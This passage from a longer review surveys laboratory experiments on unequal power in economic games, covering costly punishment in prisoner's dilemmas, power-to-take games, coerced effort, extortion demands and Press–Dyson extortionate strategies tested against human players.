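Dreber, Rand and colleagues (2008), in *Winners don't punish*, studied people with equal power to punish. Their 104 participants played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which each round had a 0.75 probability of being followed by another. Cooperating cost a player 1 unit and gave the partner 2 units in one version and 3 in the other. Defecting took 1 unit from the partner. In half the sessions, players could also choose to punish instead of cooperating or defecting, paying 1 unit to take 4 from the partner.

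Adding punishment raised cooperation from 21.2% to 52.4% of moves in the version with the smaller benefit, and from 43.0% to 59.7% in the version with the larger one, but did not significantly change average earnings. Each punishment destroyed 5 units, and players punished in 7.6% and 5.8% of their moves, respectively, which was enough to cancel most or all of the gains from the extra cooperation. The players who earned the most tended not to punish and answered defection with defection, while low earners were more likely to answer it with punishment.

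*When Punishment Pays* objects that these players could not cooperate in any round in which they punished. It also argues that two people can already sustain cooperation with tit-for-tat, so a costly fine adds nothing. Dreber and colleagues left open what happens when power is unequal, but they suggested that a stronger individual could use punishment to dominate weaker ones, which might produce submission without cooperation.

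### Strong and weak players in London

Bone and colleagues made punishment a separate step and gave some players more power. They divided 120 participants at University College London into weak players, who could pay one unit to take one from their partner, and strong players, who could pay one unit to take four. Each person played two 50-round games, one with a partner of the same type and one with a partner of the other type. The instructions gave the length of a game only as 20 to 100 rounds and called the players "type 1" and "type 2".

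Mutual cooperation paid each player 1 unit per round, and mutual defection paid nothing. A player who defected against a cooperator earned 3 units, and the cooperator lost 2. Defecting thus earned a player 2 units more than cooperating, whatever the partner did. After seeing each other's choices, each player could pay 1 unit to fine the other. A strong player's fine was 4 units, more than the gain from defecting, but a weak player's was only 1. Either player could also sit out a round, so a strong player could not force a weak one to stay in a losing relationship.

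| | Weak, with weak partner | Weak, with strong partner | Strong, with weak partner | Strong, with strong partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 70% | 77% | 78% | 84% |
| Punished a defector, having cooperated | 25% | 31% | 59% | 39% |
| Punished a defector, having also defected | 7% | 11% | 27% | 23% |
| Punished a cooperator | 3% | 4% | 9% | 5% |
| Sat out the round | 12% | 19% | 4% | 8% |

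*Except for the last row, the percentages leave out rounds in which either player sat out.*

Both strong and weak punishers cooperated more with a strong partner than with a weak one. Unequal pairs cooperated in about 77.5% of cases, halfway between the rates for pairs of weak players and pairs of strong players, so inequality itself seems to have made little difference.

The fines were frequent enough to explain why weak players were careful with strong partners. A strong player who had cooperated punished a defection 59% of the time, which cost the defector about 2.4 units on average. Cooperating with a strong partner brought an average fine of about 0.4 units. Defecting therefore added about 2 units to the average fine, which cancelled the gain from defecting. Between two weak players, defecting added only about 0.2 units.

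Bone and colleagues did not compare earnings, because these depend on the costs and benefits that the experimenters choose, but the averages allow a rough estimate of the gap. Strong and weak players cooperated about equally often in unequal pairs, so they earned similar amounts before punishment. Strong players then punished in roughly 13–20% of the rounds that both played, which left the weak player about 0.3 to 0.6 units per round behind. Strong players punished only 9% of their partners' cooperative moves, but weak players cooperated so often that these cases made up between a third and a half of all the punishments by strong players.

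### What defectors did after a punishment

The prediction also covers how punishment affects behavior in the next round. Defectors switched to cooperation 48% of the time if their partner had cooperated, and 10% if their partner had also defected. Adding a fine did not raise either rate.

| Defector | Cooperated next round, no punishment | Cooperated next round, after punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, with either type of partner | 43% | 35% |
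| Strong, with weak partner | 59% | 61% |
| Strong, with strong partner | 71% | 22% |

Only the drop between two strong players is a clear effect. The figures for weak defectors combine punishments by weak and strong partners. Bone and colleagues found no clear sign that a strong partner's fine worked better on weak defectors than a weak partner's, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule it out.

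The standard errors imply that the drop from 71% to 22% is based on about 50 punishments, which came from at most 30 pairs. A few pairs in long feuds could account for much of the drop. Players also chose when to punish. If they were more likely to punish someone who had defected several times in a row, that person would probably have defected again without the fine.

### Retaliation and withdrawal

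Bone and colleagues counted an act as retaliation if a player defected, received a fine for it, and then punished the same partner in the next round even though the partner had cooperated. Weak players retaliated against strong partners in 21% of the cases where they could have, about as often as strong players did (24%). Nobody retaliated against a weak punisher.

This is the opposite of what the fish results would suggest. If fear of a stronger partner had prevented retaliation, weak players should have held back, and strong players should have retaliated freely against weak ones. People seem instead to have responded to the size of their loss, which was four units when a strong player fined them and one unit when a weak player did.

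The evidence is thin, however, because players had only 107 chances to retaliate in the experiment. The standard errors suggest that weak players had about 45 of these against strong partners and used about ten. Perhaps two dozen of the chances were against weak punishers. Some weak players do retaliate, but there were too few chances to establish how often they do so or that weak punishers are safe from retaliation.

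Withdrawal was more common. Weak players sat out 19% of rounds with a strong partner and 12% with a weak one. Both weak and strong players were more likely to sit out after a fine, which suggests that some avoided further punishment by withdrawing instead of cooperating. Players may also have sat out in response to their partner's defection, since they did so less often when their partner had cooperated. Sitting out did not seem to help, because defectors became less likely to switch to cooperation after their partner sat out.

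### Choosing how much to cooperate

In the first experiment, a defector could only keep defecting or switch to full cooperation. If the partner's cooperation was already enough to prompt the switch, a fine could not increase the defector's cooperation any further. In *Power Asymmetries and Punishment in a Prisoner’s Dilemma with Variable Cooperative Investment*, Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2016) therefore let players choose how much to cooperate.

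In pairs, 120 students each chose a time between zero and five seconds. The pair cooperated for the shorter of the two times, and both players earned 1 unit per second. The player who chose the shorter time also received a bonus of 6 units, which the two split if they chose the same time. If both chose five seconds, each earned 8 units. If one chose four instead, that player earned 10 and the partner 4. Each player thus had a reason to choose a slightly shorter time than the other, and if both kept doing so they would reach zero and earn only 3 units each.

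Weak players again punished at 1:1, but strong players now punished at 1:6. A strong player's fine would cut the 10 units in this example to 4, half of what the fined player would have earned by matching the partner. The games again lasted 50 rounds, and players could sit out.

| | Weak, with weak partner | Weak, with strong partner | Strong, with weak partner | Strong, with strong partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
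| Median cooperation, in seconds | 2.51 | 3.32 | 3.24 | 3.85 |
| Punished a partner who chose less | 19% | 14% | 41% | 30% |
| Punished a partner who chose more | 3% | 7% | 17% | 16% |
| Sat out the round | 1% | 7% | 1% | 2% |

Players of both types still cooperated most with a strong partner, and cooperation in unequal pairs again fell between the levels in the two kinds of equal pair. The statistical support for this pattern was weaker than in the first experiment. Strong players again punished more than weak ones, especially when their partner was weak.

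Punishment still did not make people cooperate more. Players who had chosen less time than their partner were about as likely to increase it in the next round whether or not the partner had fined them. The earlier sharp fall in cooperation after a fine between strong players did not reappear, which is another reason to treat that result with caution.

In the follow-up, weak players punished strong partners less often than weak partners, as the hierarchy prediction implies, whereas in the first experiment they had punished strong partners more often. Players of both types still retaliated, and Bone and colleagues found no clear difference in retaliation according to the player's own power or whether the pair was equal. The follow-up therefore gives little support to the earlier finding that weak punishers escape retaliation.

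People sat out about 3% of rounds in the second experiment, compared with 11% in the first. A likely reason is that cooperators in the first experiment lost 2 units if their partner defected, while players in the second who chose more time than their partner lost nothing unless one of them punished.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2022) later found that unequal power reduced cooperation. In *The Effects of Social Distance and Asymmetric Reward and Punishment*, 80 students played 50 rounds with a close friend and 50 with a stranger. As in the game of Dreber and colleagues, players could punish instead of cooperating or defecting. Half of the students were in equal pairs, where both players punished at 1:2. The others were in unequal pairs, where one player punished at 1:4 and the other at 1:2. Cooperation was 63% in the equal pairs and 50% in the unequal ones, with little difference between strong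 and weak players.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that unequal power led friends to compare themselves with each other, because the reduction came mainly from games between friends. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08), and only 20 people had the stronger punishment. The paper also gives contradictory results on whether unequal pairs punished more or less often than equal ones, so it is weak evidence against the pattern in London.

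### Why the fines added so little

The follow-up is evidence against the idea that all-or-nothing choices had hidden the benefit of punishment. It does not rule the idea out, because Bone and colleagues tested whether players increased their cooperation, not by how much. Players also learned only whether their partner had chosen more, less or the same. If a player went from one second to three after a fine while the partner stayed at five, the partner would still have learned only that the player chose less, and might have punished again.

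Another explanation is that punishment by strong players looked illegitimate. A strong player who punishes loses much less than the target, so the target may see the fine as an attempt to get ahead. Raihani and Bshary (2019), in *Punishment*, argue that getting ahead is often the real motive. They note that people rarely punish cooperators at a 1:1 ratio, where the punisher loses as much as the target. In both London experiments, strong players punished cooperative partners more often than weak players did, as this account predicts. *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* reports related evidence from a one-shot game with 950 participants, in which some punishers received a bonus for punishing.

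But illegitimacy does not explain the London results very well. A weak player cannot do the same damage in return, so they should have at least as much reason as a strong player to resent a strong partner's fine. Yet the sharp drop in cooperation occurred between two strong players, and only in the first experiment. Bone and colleagues did not ask the players what they thought of the punishments, so it is unclear whether the players considered them unfair.

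The number of players probably matters more. In a pair, defecting already punishes one specific person, so fines add less than they do in a group. Fines raised contributions in the Bonn groups with a single punisher, which fits this explanation, but the weak members of those groups could not punish back. The difference between the Bonn and London results could therefore come from the possibility of retaliation, the size of the group, or both.

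The results of Dreber and colleagues also suggest that fines add less when cooperation is already easy to sustain. The probability of another round was 0.75. Under the stricter condition given at the start, which allows for doubt about the partner, cooperation required a probability of 0.8 in the version with the smaller benefit and 0.67 in the version with the larger one. Punishment raised cooperation by 31 percentage points with the smaller benefit and 17 with the larger. Players in London could expect at least 20 rounds together, so they had good reason to cooperate even without fines.

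Bone and colleagues give further reasons why their players might have behaved differently from fish. The fines were small, known sums, while a female cleaner that provokes a male risks serious injury. A male can also become more aggressive if she resists, but the players could not increase their fines. Labels such as "type 1" may not have made anyone feel dominant or subordinate. A defector also earned more than a cooperative partner even after a strong player's fine, so a player who mainly wanted to beat the partner had little reason to stop defecting. In the follow-up, for example, a player who chose four seconds against a partner's five ended with 4 units after the fine, and the partner who imposed it ended with 3.

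### Separating the threat from the fine

The threat of fines may have increased cooperation, even though individual fines had no visible benefit. In both experiments, players cooperated more with strong partners, and the experimenters decided who was strong. Players who took the threat seriously would have cooperated and usually avoided a fine. Those fined for defecting were the ones the threat had failed to deter, so their later behaviour may understate how much the power to punish increased cooperation.

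A better experiment would have the computer carry out a random selection of the punishments that players choose, without telling the targets about the rest. The researchers could then compare defectors who were punished with those whose partners' punishments were not carried out. This would remove the problem that people choose which defectors to punish. The experiment would also need games without punishment, which neither London experiment included, to measure the effect of the threat.

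One experiment could test why pairs differ from groups by using both, with and without the ability to punish back, and always telling players who had fined them. Bone and colleagues also propose letting players increase their fines, asking them whether each punishment was fair, and removing the option to sit out. Removing that option would show whether weak players cooperate more without it, but would also leave them unprotected against a strong partner who defects and punishes them anyway.

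## Power-to-take games and demands backed by punishment

Strong players in the London games could fine a partner who defected, but power can also be used to take part of what someone else has earned. In power-to-take games, the strong player claims a share of the weak player's income, and the weak player can respond only by destroying that income before it is taken. In other games, the strong player demands money or work and can punish a refusal.

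### The price of revenge

In *Emotional Hazard in a Power-to-take Experiment* (Bosman and van Winden, 2002), two players, a taker and a responder, first earn money separately. The taker then claims a share t of the responder's income. Before the money changes hands, the responder may destroy any share d of that income. The responder cannot destroy any of the taker's own earnings. If the responder earned E, the taker receives t(1 − d)E and the responder keeps (1 − t)(1 − d)E. They play once. Bosman and van Winden compare the taker to a government that sets a tax, a monopolist that sets a price or an employer that sets the terms of a job. Taxpayers, buyers and workers can respond by earning less, buying less or working less, even when this hurts them too.

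Suppose the responder has €10 and the taker claims 60%. Destroying €2.50 leaves the responder €1 poorer and the taker €1.50 poorer. If the taker claims 90%, the responder can destroy the whole €10 at a cost of €1, and the taker loses €9. In general, when the taker claims a share t, every euro the responder gives up costs the taker t/(1 − t) euros.

| Share claimed | Responder would keep | Taker would get | Taker's loss for each euro the responder gives up |
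|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | €7 | €3 | €0.43 |
| 50% | €5 | €5 | €1.00 |
| 60% | €4 | €6 | €1.50 |
| 70% | €3 | €7 | €2.33 |
| 90% | €1 | €9 | €9.00 |

The last column shows the responder's punishment effectiveness. In most of the earlier experiments the experimenter fixed this number, but here the taker's claim determines it, and revenge costs the responder less as the claim grows.

A selfish responder would not destroy income to punish a claim below 100%, because doing so only loses money. A taker who can choose whole percentages should therefore claim at least 99% and expect to get it. A responder who dislikes earning less than the taker might destroy income, but only when the claim is above one half. If both players start with €10 and the taker claims 70%, they end with €17 and €3. If the responder destroys everything, they end with €10 and nothing, which narrows the gap from €14 to €10.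 At a claim below one half, destroying income widens the gap. Destroying income never lets the responder catch up with the taker.

### What takers and responders did

Bosman and van Winden recruited 78 people, almost all students at the University of Amsterdam. The players worked for half an hour at a computer task, searching for the highest point on an invisible hill, and most earned the maximum of 15 guilders (about $7.50). Neither the experimenters nor the other players could find out who made which decision.

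The takers claimed 58.5% on average, and 70% was the most common choice. Eight of the 39 responders destroyed income. One destroyed 30%, one 99% and the other six all of it. The working paper, *The Behavioral Impact of Emotions in a Power-to-Take Game* (2000), lists every pair's choices, so readers can calculate what the takers gained from claims of different sizes.

| Share claimed | Pairs | Responders who destroyed income | Taker's average gain, in guilders |
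|---|---|---|---|
| 0–40% | 9 | 0 | 3.1 |
| 50–67% | 11 | 0 | 8.8 |
| 70% | 11 | 3 | 8.2 |
| 75–100% | 8 | 5 | 4.6 |

No responder destroyed income when the taker claimed two-thirds of it or less. When takers claimed more than 70%, most responders destroyed their income, and those takers gained little more than half as much as takers who claimed between 50% and 67%. There were too few pairs to locate the turning point precisely, but the takers seem to have known roughly where it was. Many said afterwards that they wanted as much money as possible and had held back only because they expected the responder to destroy the income if they claimed more.

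The threat of revenge therefore limited what the strong players took, but it did not protect the weak players very well. After the game, takers had 21.5 guilders on average and responders 5.5, although nearly all pairs had started with equal amounts. On average, responders destroyed 19% of their income. Bosman and van Winden call the risk of such destruction "emotional hazard", a cost of taking that standard economic models leave out.

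Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's model of inequality aversion, which assumes that people dislike unequal earnings, predicts the responders' behaviour fairly well. It implies that they will never destroy income when the claim is below one half and will usually destroy all or nothing. But it also predicts that 40% of takers will take nothing and that none will claim more than two-thirds, whereas in Amsterdam 8% took nothing and 49% claimed 70% or more.

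### Anger and disappointed expectations

After the game, the responders rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they had felt each of 11 emotions when they learned of the claim. Those who destroyed income reported much more irritation than those who did not (5.88 against 3.58) and much more contempt (5.25 against 2.42). Responders facing larger claims also reported more envy and less joy, but neither emotion predicted destruction in this experiment. Ratings of "anger" did not predict it either (4.00 against 3.32), though people who reported anger also tended to report irritation. When researchers say that anger drives destruction, they mean this group of hostile feelings.

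Destroying income was also related to what responders had expected. Of the 22 responders who stated what share they had expected the taker to claim, all who destroyed income had expected a smaller claim. Bosman and van Winden estimate that a responder was more likely than not to destroy income once the claim exceeded the expectation by more than 20 percentage points. Yet disappointed responders did not report stronger emotions than others who faced the same claim. Bosman and van Winden suggest that expectations reflect a norm, and that people who are already angry feel entitled to act on their anger when the other person has broken that norm.

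One weakness of this evidence is that the responders described their feelings and expectations after they had acted, and someone who has just destroyed 15 guilders has a reason to remember being irritated. Ben-Shakhar and colleagues recorded skin conductance, which rises with emotional arousal, and found that both arousal and reported anger were associated with destruction in a power-to-take game. That makes it unlikely that the anger was only an excuse, but it does not prove that the anger caused the destruction. Judging a claim to be outrageous might cause a responder both to become angry and to destroy the money, and the responder might destroy it even when calm.

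Anger requires somebody to blame, so people should resist an unfair outcome less when nobody chose it. Blount found this in 1995 with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can reject the proposal, leaving both with nothing. People rejected low offers more often when another person had chosen them than when a computer had drawn them at random. The trustees in Houser's experiment, by contrast, returned about as much when the investor chose the threat as when it was random. They faced only the possibility of a fine, while a responder in the power-to-take game has already learned of a loss.

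### Earned money, groups and larger stakes

Bosman, Sutter and van Winden (2005) tested whether it matters in this game that players have worked for their money. Bosman, Hennig-Schmidt and van Winden (2006) replaced the individual players with groups. In both studies, the responders who destroyed income were again typically those who had expected a smaller claim.

The same three researchers also ran the game in Chengdu, China, where they could afford to offer much larger sums (Bosman, Hennig-Schmidt and van Winden 2016, *Emotion at Stake*). They gave 72 students 30 yuan each and another 72 students 300 yuan each. The larger sum was about 40% of the average monthly income in urban Chengdu and slightly more than the rural average. They compared the results with those of 40 pairs from the 2005 study in Amsterdam and Innsbruck, who had received their money without working for it.

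| Experiment | Money at stake | Average claim | Responders who destroyed something | Average share destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, earned money | about $7.50 | 58.5% | 21% | 19% |
| Amsterdam and Innsbruck, given money | about €7 | 60% | – | 25% |
| Chengdu, low stakes | about €4 | 59% | 47% | 28% |
| Chengdu, high stakes | about €40 | 69% | 39% | 22% |

The first two rows show no sign that people defend earned money more fiercely than money they were given, but the comparison is rough because the rows come from separate experiments.

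Multiplying the stakes by ten had no clear effect on the average claim (p = 0.12) or the average share destroyed (p = 0.47), but it changed which claims responders resisted. With 300 yuan at stake, the estimated chance of destruction was practically zero for claims of up to 40%, and it stayed below the low-stakes level until the claim reached about 80%. Above that point, responders with high stakes were more likely to destroy their money than those with low stakes. Bosman and colleagues think that a large sum helps people control their anger, but only up to a point. Revenge also becomes less expensive as the claim rises, since destroying 300 yuan costs the responder 120 yuan when the claim is 60% but only 30 yuan when it is 90%. Each condition had only 36 pairs, all in one session, so the crossover at 80% needs to be replicated.

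Two of the Amsterdam findings did not fully replicate in Chengdu. Responders there often destroyed some of their income but not all of it. Of those who destroyed any, only nine of 17 with low stakes and nine of 14 with high stakes destroyed half or more. Responders' expectations also made no difference to what they did.

The link with emotions did carry over. In Europe and in the low-stakes sessions in Chengdu, the size of the claim no longer predicted destruction once Bosman and colleagues accounted for responders' emotions. With high stakes, emotions explained only part of the effect. These results probably somewhat overstate the role of emotions, because the researchers built their measure from the emotions that had predicted destruction in the same data. Researchers have also studied how robust these results are, as in the working paper *On the Robustness of Emotions and Behavior in a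 Power-to-Take Game Experiment* (2013).

### Two responders

When a taker faces two responders, each responder can leave revenge to the other. Suppose each has €10 and the taker claims 60% from both. If one responder destroys all €10, the taker loses €6, and the other responder has the satisfaction of seeing this while keeping €4. Revenge becomes a public good, like the punishment of free riders in a group.

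Reuben and van Winden ran this game with 177 participants in Amsterdam (*Reciprocity and Emotions when Reciprocators know each other*, 2004; published in 2008 under a different title). In some groups, all three players were strangers. In others, the two responders had signed up for the experiment together, and the taker knew this but did not know who they were. Takers claimed about the same share in both cases. But friends destroyed more than strangers when the claim was high, and were more likely to choose the same level of destruction as each other.

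Reuben and van Winden attribute this coordination to how friends feel about each other's response. A responder who destroys nothing while a friend destroys everything may look like a coward, and one who destroys far more than the friend may look foolish. The responders could not affect each other's earnings, so this pressure was not financial. The experiment also improved on earlier evidence about expectations, because responders stated theirs before seeing the claim. The gap between the actual and the expected claim predicted both emotions and destruction much better than the gap between the actual claim and the one responders considered fair.

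### Senior and junior workers

Nikiforakis, Oechssler and Shah (2014), in *Hierarchy, coercion, and exploitation*, studied a game in which the strong player moves last, unlike in a power-to-take game, where the weak player does. A senior worker tells a junior worker how much effort to put into a joint project, on a scale from 0 to 10. The junior may choose any other level. The senior sees the choice and can then punish at an effectiveness of 1:5. Without punishment, an effort of e pays the senior 12 + 2e and the junior 24 − 2e. The total is always 36, so effort only shifts money from the junior to the senior. An effort of 3 gives each of them 18, and Nikiforakis and colleagues count any effort above 3 as exploitation.

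Selfish seniors would never pay to punish, so selfish juniors would make no effort. The prediction changes if seniors dislike earning less than their juniors. Five units of punishment cost the senior one unit and narrow the gap by four, so a senior willing to give up more than a quarter of a unit of income to narrow the gap by one unit will punish an effort below 3. At efforts above 3, the senior already earns more, and punishing would only widen the gap. On this account, the senior can credibly demand an effort of up to 3, where both earn the same, but cannot use the threat of punishment to earn more than the junior.

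In Melbourne, 40 pairs played the game for ten rounds with the same partner. In half of the pairs, both players knew how effort affected both incomes. In the other half, the juniors knew only their own payoffs and that more effort was good for the senior. The working paper of 2012 gives these averages per round:

| | Junior knows the senior's payoffs | Junior does not |
|---|---|---|
| Effort demanded | 4.66 | 6.35 |
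| Effort given | 3.03 | 3.64 |
| Punishment units imposed | 2.49 | 4.10 |
| Junior's final earnings | 15.5 | 12.4 |
| Senior's final earnings (calculated) | 17.6 | 18.4 |

Juniors who could see the seniors' payoffs refused to be exploited. Seniors asked for more effort than would equalise earnings, but got almost exactly the equalising level. They would have done slightly better by asking for an effort of 3 and never punishing. When the payoffs were hidden, seniors got more than an equal share, even though juniors fell further short of the demand, by 2.72 units on average compared with 1.63 under full information. The juniors probably guessed that the seniors would take advantage of their ignorance.

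When the payoffs were hidden, seniors gained less than one unit per round and juniors lost about three. Punishment accounted for the part of the juniors' loss that the seniors did not gain. Seniors punished more when the payoffs were hidden, even for the same effort and disobedience.

Punishment did not make juniors work harder in the following round. It had no visible effect with full information and a slightly negative effect with hidden payoffs. This may be because obeying gained juniors almost nothing. In the working paper's estimates, an additional unit of effort cost a junior 2 units and reduced their punishment in that round by about 2.2. These are averages over all levels of effort, and juniors who made very little effort may have gained more by obeying.

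Seniors seem to have considered a moderate amount of exploitation acceptable if the junior could not detect it. In a questionnaire that paid people for matching the majority's answer, seniors rated a demand for an effort of 5 on a scale from 1 (very acceptable) to 4 (very unacceptable). They rated it 2.30 in the groups where the junior could see the payoffs and 1.45 in the groups where the payoffs were hidden.

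After ten rounds, the experimenters swapped the roles without warning, and everyone now knew all the payoffs. In pairs where the payoffs had been hidden, each extra unit of effort the first senior had received was associated with 0.68 more units for the second senior, the former junior. The former juniors were mostly taking back what they had lost. Participants considered it acceptable to demand 5 from someone who had demanded 5, but not 7. The relationship was weaker in pairs that had always had full information, and was statistically significant only when Nikiforakis and colleagues left out one unusual pair.

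In this experiment, seniors demanded effort to raise their own pay directly. Nikiforakis, Oechssler and Shah (2015) later had managers compete for a large bonus, and found that bonuses can harm the managers' subordinates (*Managerial bonuses, subordinates' disobedience, and coercion*).

### Paying tribute

In *Extortion in the laboratory*, Bolle, Breitmoser and Schlächter (2011) created the extortion game described at the start, in which the same two players meet for 15 rounds. The demand is explicit and the punishment for refusing it is a separate move, unlike with extortionate strategies in a repeated dilemma.

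For a fixed fee of a quarter of their own endowment, strong players could punish a target by taking away as much of the target's money as they liked. In the extreme case, each unit spent on punishment removed 16 units from the target, which implies that the target had started with four times as much as the punisher. Most targets paid, and hardly any refused every demand. Nikiforakis and colleagues report that targets became more likely to accept over the course of the game, even though the demands also grew.

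Actual punishment, unlike the threat of it, did not have this effect. Targets either ignored it or became less willing to pay. The London results were similar, and the same caution about comparing fined and unfined players applies here. Bolle and colleagues find that the punishers' behaviour is compatible with spite, meaning that punishers put some value on the other player's losses. Spite would make the threat credible even when punishing brings in no money later.

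*Peer effects on compliance with extortive requests* describes a later version of the game in which targets were much less obedient. In Rome, 171 students played ten rounds in groups of one extorter and two targets. The targets earned money by answering three quiz questions per round. The extorter could ask each target for any part of their earnings, and could punish a target by removing up to three of their questions in the next round, at a cost of 10 tokens per question. Punishing a target also reduced the income that the extorter could later take a share of.

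Extorters demanded between 32% and 48% of the targets' earnings, depending on the version of the game, and demanded the most when they had no other income. Targets paid only about 30% of the amount demanded. Extorters punished in about a third of cases, by the study's counts, usually by removing just one question. Compliance rose by about six percentage points after each question removed, so punishment worked better than in the two-player game. In the final round, when punishment was impossible, targets still paid 17.5% of the demand, so fear accounted for only part of what they paid.

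In one version, targets learned how much the other target had paid in the previous round. Those whose counterpart had paid at least 30% of the demand paid 47% of what was demanded of them, and the others paid 23%. The two targets' compliance differed by 42 percentage points in the first round and by about eight from the second round on. Punishment no longer had a measurable effect on compliance in this version. The researchers conclude that the targets conformed to each other, but both targets faced the same extorter, so some of the similarity could come from reacting to the same person. The information did not raise compliance overall, since targets paid about 33% of the demand with or without it.

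### Why weak players resist in one game and pay in another

If players were selfish, responders in the power-to-take game would give up nearly everything, and players facing demands in the other games would pay nothing. In the experiments, responders resisted more than this, and players facing demands paid more. The predictions differ because of the order of moves. In the power-to-take game the responder moves last, so the taker can't react when the responder destroys income. In the games with demands, a junior worker or a target who refuses has to wait for the other player's reaction, and will meet the same player again in the next round.

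How the weak players then responded depended largely on how much they stood to lose by refusing. In Rome, targets withheld roughly 19 to 26 tokens per round of what the extorter had asked for and lost roughly 17 to 22 through punishment, so paying in full would not have left them clearly better off even if it had prevented every fine. Junior workers in Melbourne were in much the same position. In the original extortion game, where a single refusal could cost a target everything, most targets paid. Responders in the power-to-take game likewise took revenge mainly when the claim had left them little to lose by it.

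Fairness mattered as well as price. Price alone cannot explain why responders destroyed income, because they never gained money by doing so. In the extortion game, most demands would have given the two players equal earnings, because the strong player had started with less. Targets who paid may have been persuaded by the fairness of the division or by the threat, and the experiment does not show which. Junior workers with full information likewise went as far as equality but no further. In the power-to-take game, the players usually started with equal incomes, so any claim made them unequal. Responders in Amsterdam still put up with claims of up to two-thirds. They may have assumed that someone who could take everything would take at least half, which would explain why their expectations predicted revenge better than their idea of a fair claim did.

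Other weak players can make a weak player more likely to resist or more likely to give in. Friends in Amsterdam joined each other in destroying their money, while targets in Rome paid more when the other target had paid and less when the other had refused. So even a strong player who can punish each weak player separately may depend on how the first one responds.

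## Repeated dilemmas in which only one player can replace a partner

In the extortion games, the strong player named a sum and could punish anyone who refused to pay it. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player can get a similar result without making a demand or paying to fine the partner. The player cooperates just often enough to make the partner's cooperation worthwhile, and defects the rest of the time. People who meet such a partner on equal terms tend to withhold some cooperation, which usually lowers the exploiter's payoff more than their own. This response changed when the exploiter could also replace them.

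### How an extortionate strategy splits the gain

Press and Dyson (2012) discovered a precise form of this behaviour. In *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, they proved that one player can fix the ratio between the two players' surpluses, whatever the other player does. A surplus is what each player earns above the payoff from mutual defection.

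With the payoffs of 50, 30, 10 and 0 cents from the example at the start, an extortioner who wants three times the partner's surplus would defect in the first round and then need to remember only the previous one.

| Last round | Extortioner's surplus minus three times the partner's, in cents | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next | Change in the extortioner's cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
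| Both cooperated | −40 | 9/13 | −4/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | −130 | 0 | −1 |
| Only the partner cooperated | +70 | 7/13 | +7/13 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is the extortioner's chance of cooperating in the next round, minus 1 if it has just cooperated. Over a long game these changes must average zero, because the extortioner's rate of cooperation cannot keep rising or falling. Each number in the second column is 130 times the one in the last, so the second column must also average zero, which makes the extortioner's average surplus three times the partner's.

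A partner who always defects gets no cooperation in return, and both players earn 10 cents per round. If the partner always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in seven rounds out of 11. The partner then earns an average of 19.1 cents per round and the extortioner 37.3. Cooperating raises the partner's earnings by 9.1 cents and the extortioner's by 27.3, so the partner does best by cooperating in every round. Both would earn 30 cents if the extortioner did the same.

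An extortioner who demands a larger multiple gives the partner less reason to cooperate. As the multiple grows, the partner's best income falls towards 10 cents, while the extortioner's cannot exceed 43.3 cents. A multiple of one produces equal shares, and tit-for-tat is one strategy that achieves this.

Press and Dyson distinguish two kinds of partner. One adjusts to whatever earns more and ends up cooperating fully. The other realises that the extortioner could change strategy and may refuse to cooperate in the hope of better terms, like someone who rejects a low offer in the ultimatum game. Refusing is pointless if the extortioner has fixed a strategy and no longer responds to what the partner does. Extortion fails if both players try it, because neither will cooperate first.

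### Refusing a programmed extortioner

*Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) tested whether people would give in to extortion. Sixty students in Kiel and Hamburg played 60 rounds with these payoffs against a computer program, without being told what they were playing against. Thirty students played an extortioner that took either three times or one and a half times the student's surplus. The other 30 played a generous program that always cooperated after mutual cooperation, sometimes cooperated after a defection, and let the student earn at least as much as it did.

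The extortioners earned more than their partners but less than the generous programs. The harsher extortioner earned 19.2 cents per round, and its partners earned about 12.8 (calculated from their total pay). The most generous program earned 23.7 cents per round, and its partners earned about 28.0. Students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds with an extortioner and 67.7% of rounds with a generous program. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extortioner never cooperated.

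Among students facing the harsher extortioner, those who cooperated ten percentage points less often earned 1.1 cents less per round, and the program earned 2.9 cents less. Withholding cooperation thus worked like a fine that took about 2.6 cents from the program for every cent the student gave up.

It is less clear that the students meant to punish. They cooperated 81.1% of the time after the program had cooperated and 22.0% of the time after it had defected. An extortioner defects more often, so anyone who responds this way will cooperate less with it, even without meaning to punish it. But more than half of the students said a wish for equality had affected their decisions.

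People's resistance to extortion also depended on whether they knew they were playing a program. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) tested the harsher extortioner and the more generous program with 256 students at Zhejiang University. Only some of the students knew that their opponent was a program, and games lasted at least 60 or at least 500 rounds. Extortion earned more than generosity only in the long game with students who knew. There it earned 2.94 points per round, compared with 2.26 for generosity and 3 for mutual cooperation. When students played the long game without knowing, their cooperation with the extortioner fell over time.

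Long experience was therefore not enough to make people give in. They may have expected a human opponent to relent eventually, or they may have cared less about fairness when they knew they were playing a machine.

### A bonus for the winner

An extortioner who can change strategy has good reason to do so if resistance makes extortion unprofitable. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (Becks and Milinski, 2019) tested whether an outside reward would prevent that change. In Kiel, 102 students played 49 rounds in pairs, again with the same payoffs. In one version, a randomly chosen player could win €10 by earning at least 10% more than the partner, and in another, either player could win it.

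| | No bonus | One player can win it | Either player can win it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 15 | 18 | 18 |
| Cooperation | 55% | 35% | 35% |
| Rounds in which both defected | 24% | 46% | 45% |
| Earnings per round, without the bonus | 23.1 cents | 18.9 cents | 19.0 cents |

The bonus was slightly larger than what an average player earned in all 49 rounds. When only one player could win it, ten of the 18 did. Their partners could have prevented this by always defecting, which ensures that a player earns at least as much as the other, but they would have given up any chance of mutual cooperation.

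Becks and Milinski identified 19 players in the two bonus versions whose behaviour resembled extortion. Excluding the bonus, these players earned less than generous players in the game without one, so exploiting their partners was profitable only because of the €10. They did not become more cooperative when their partners defected in response. When only one player could win the bonus, the extortioners became less likely over the game to return a partner's cooperation.

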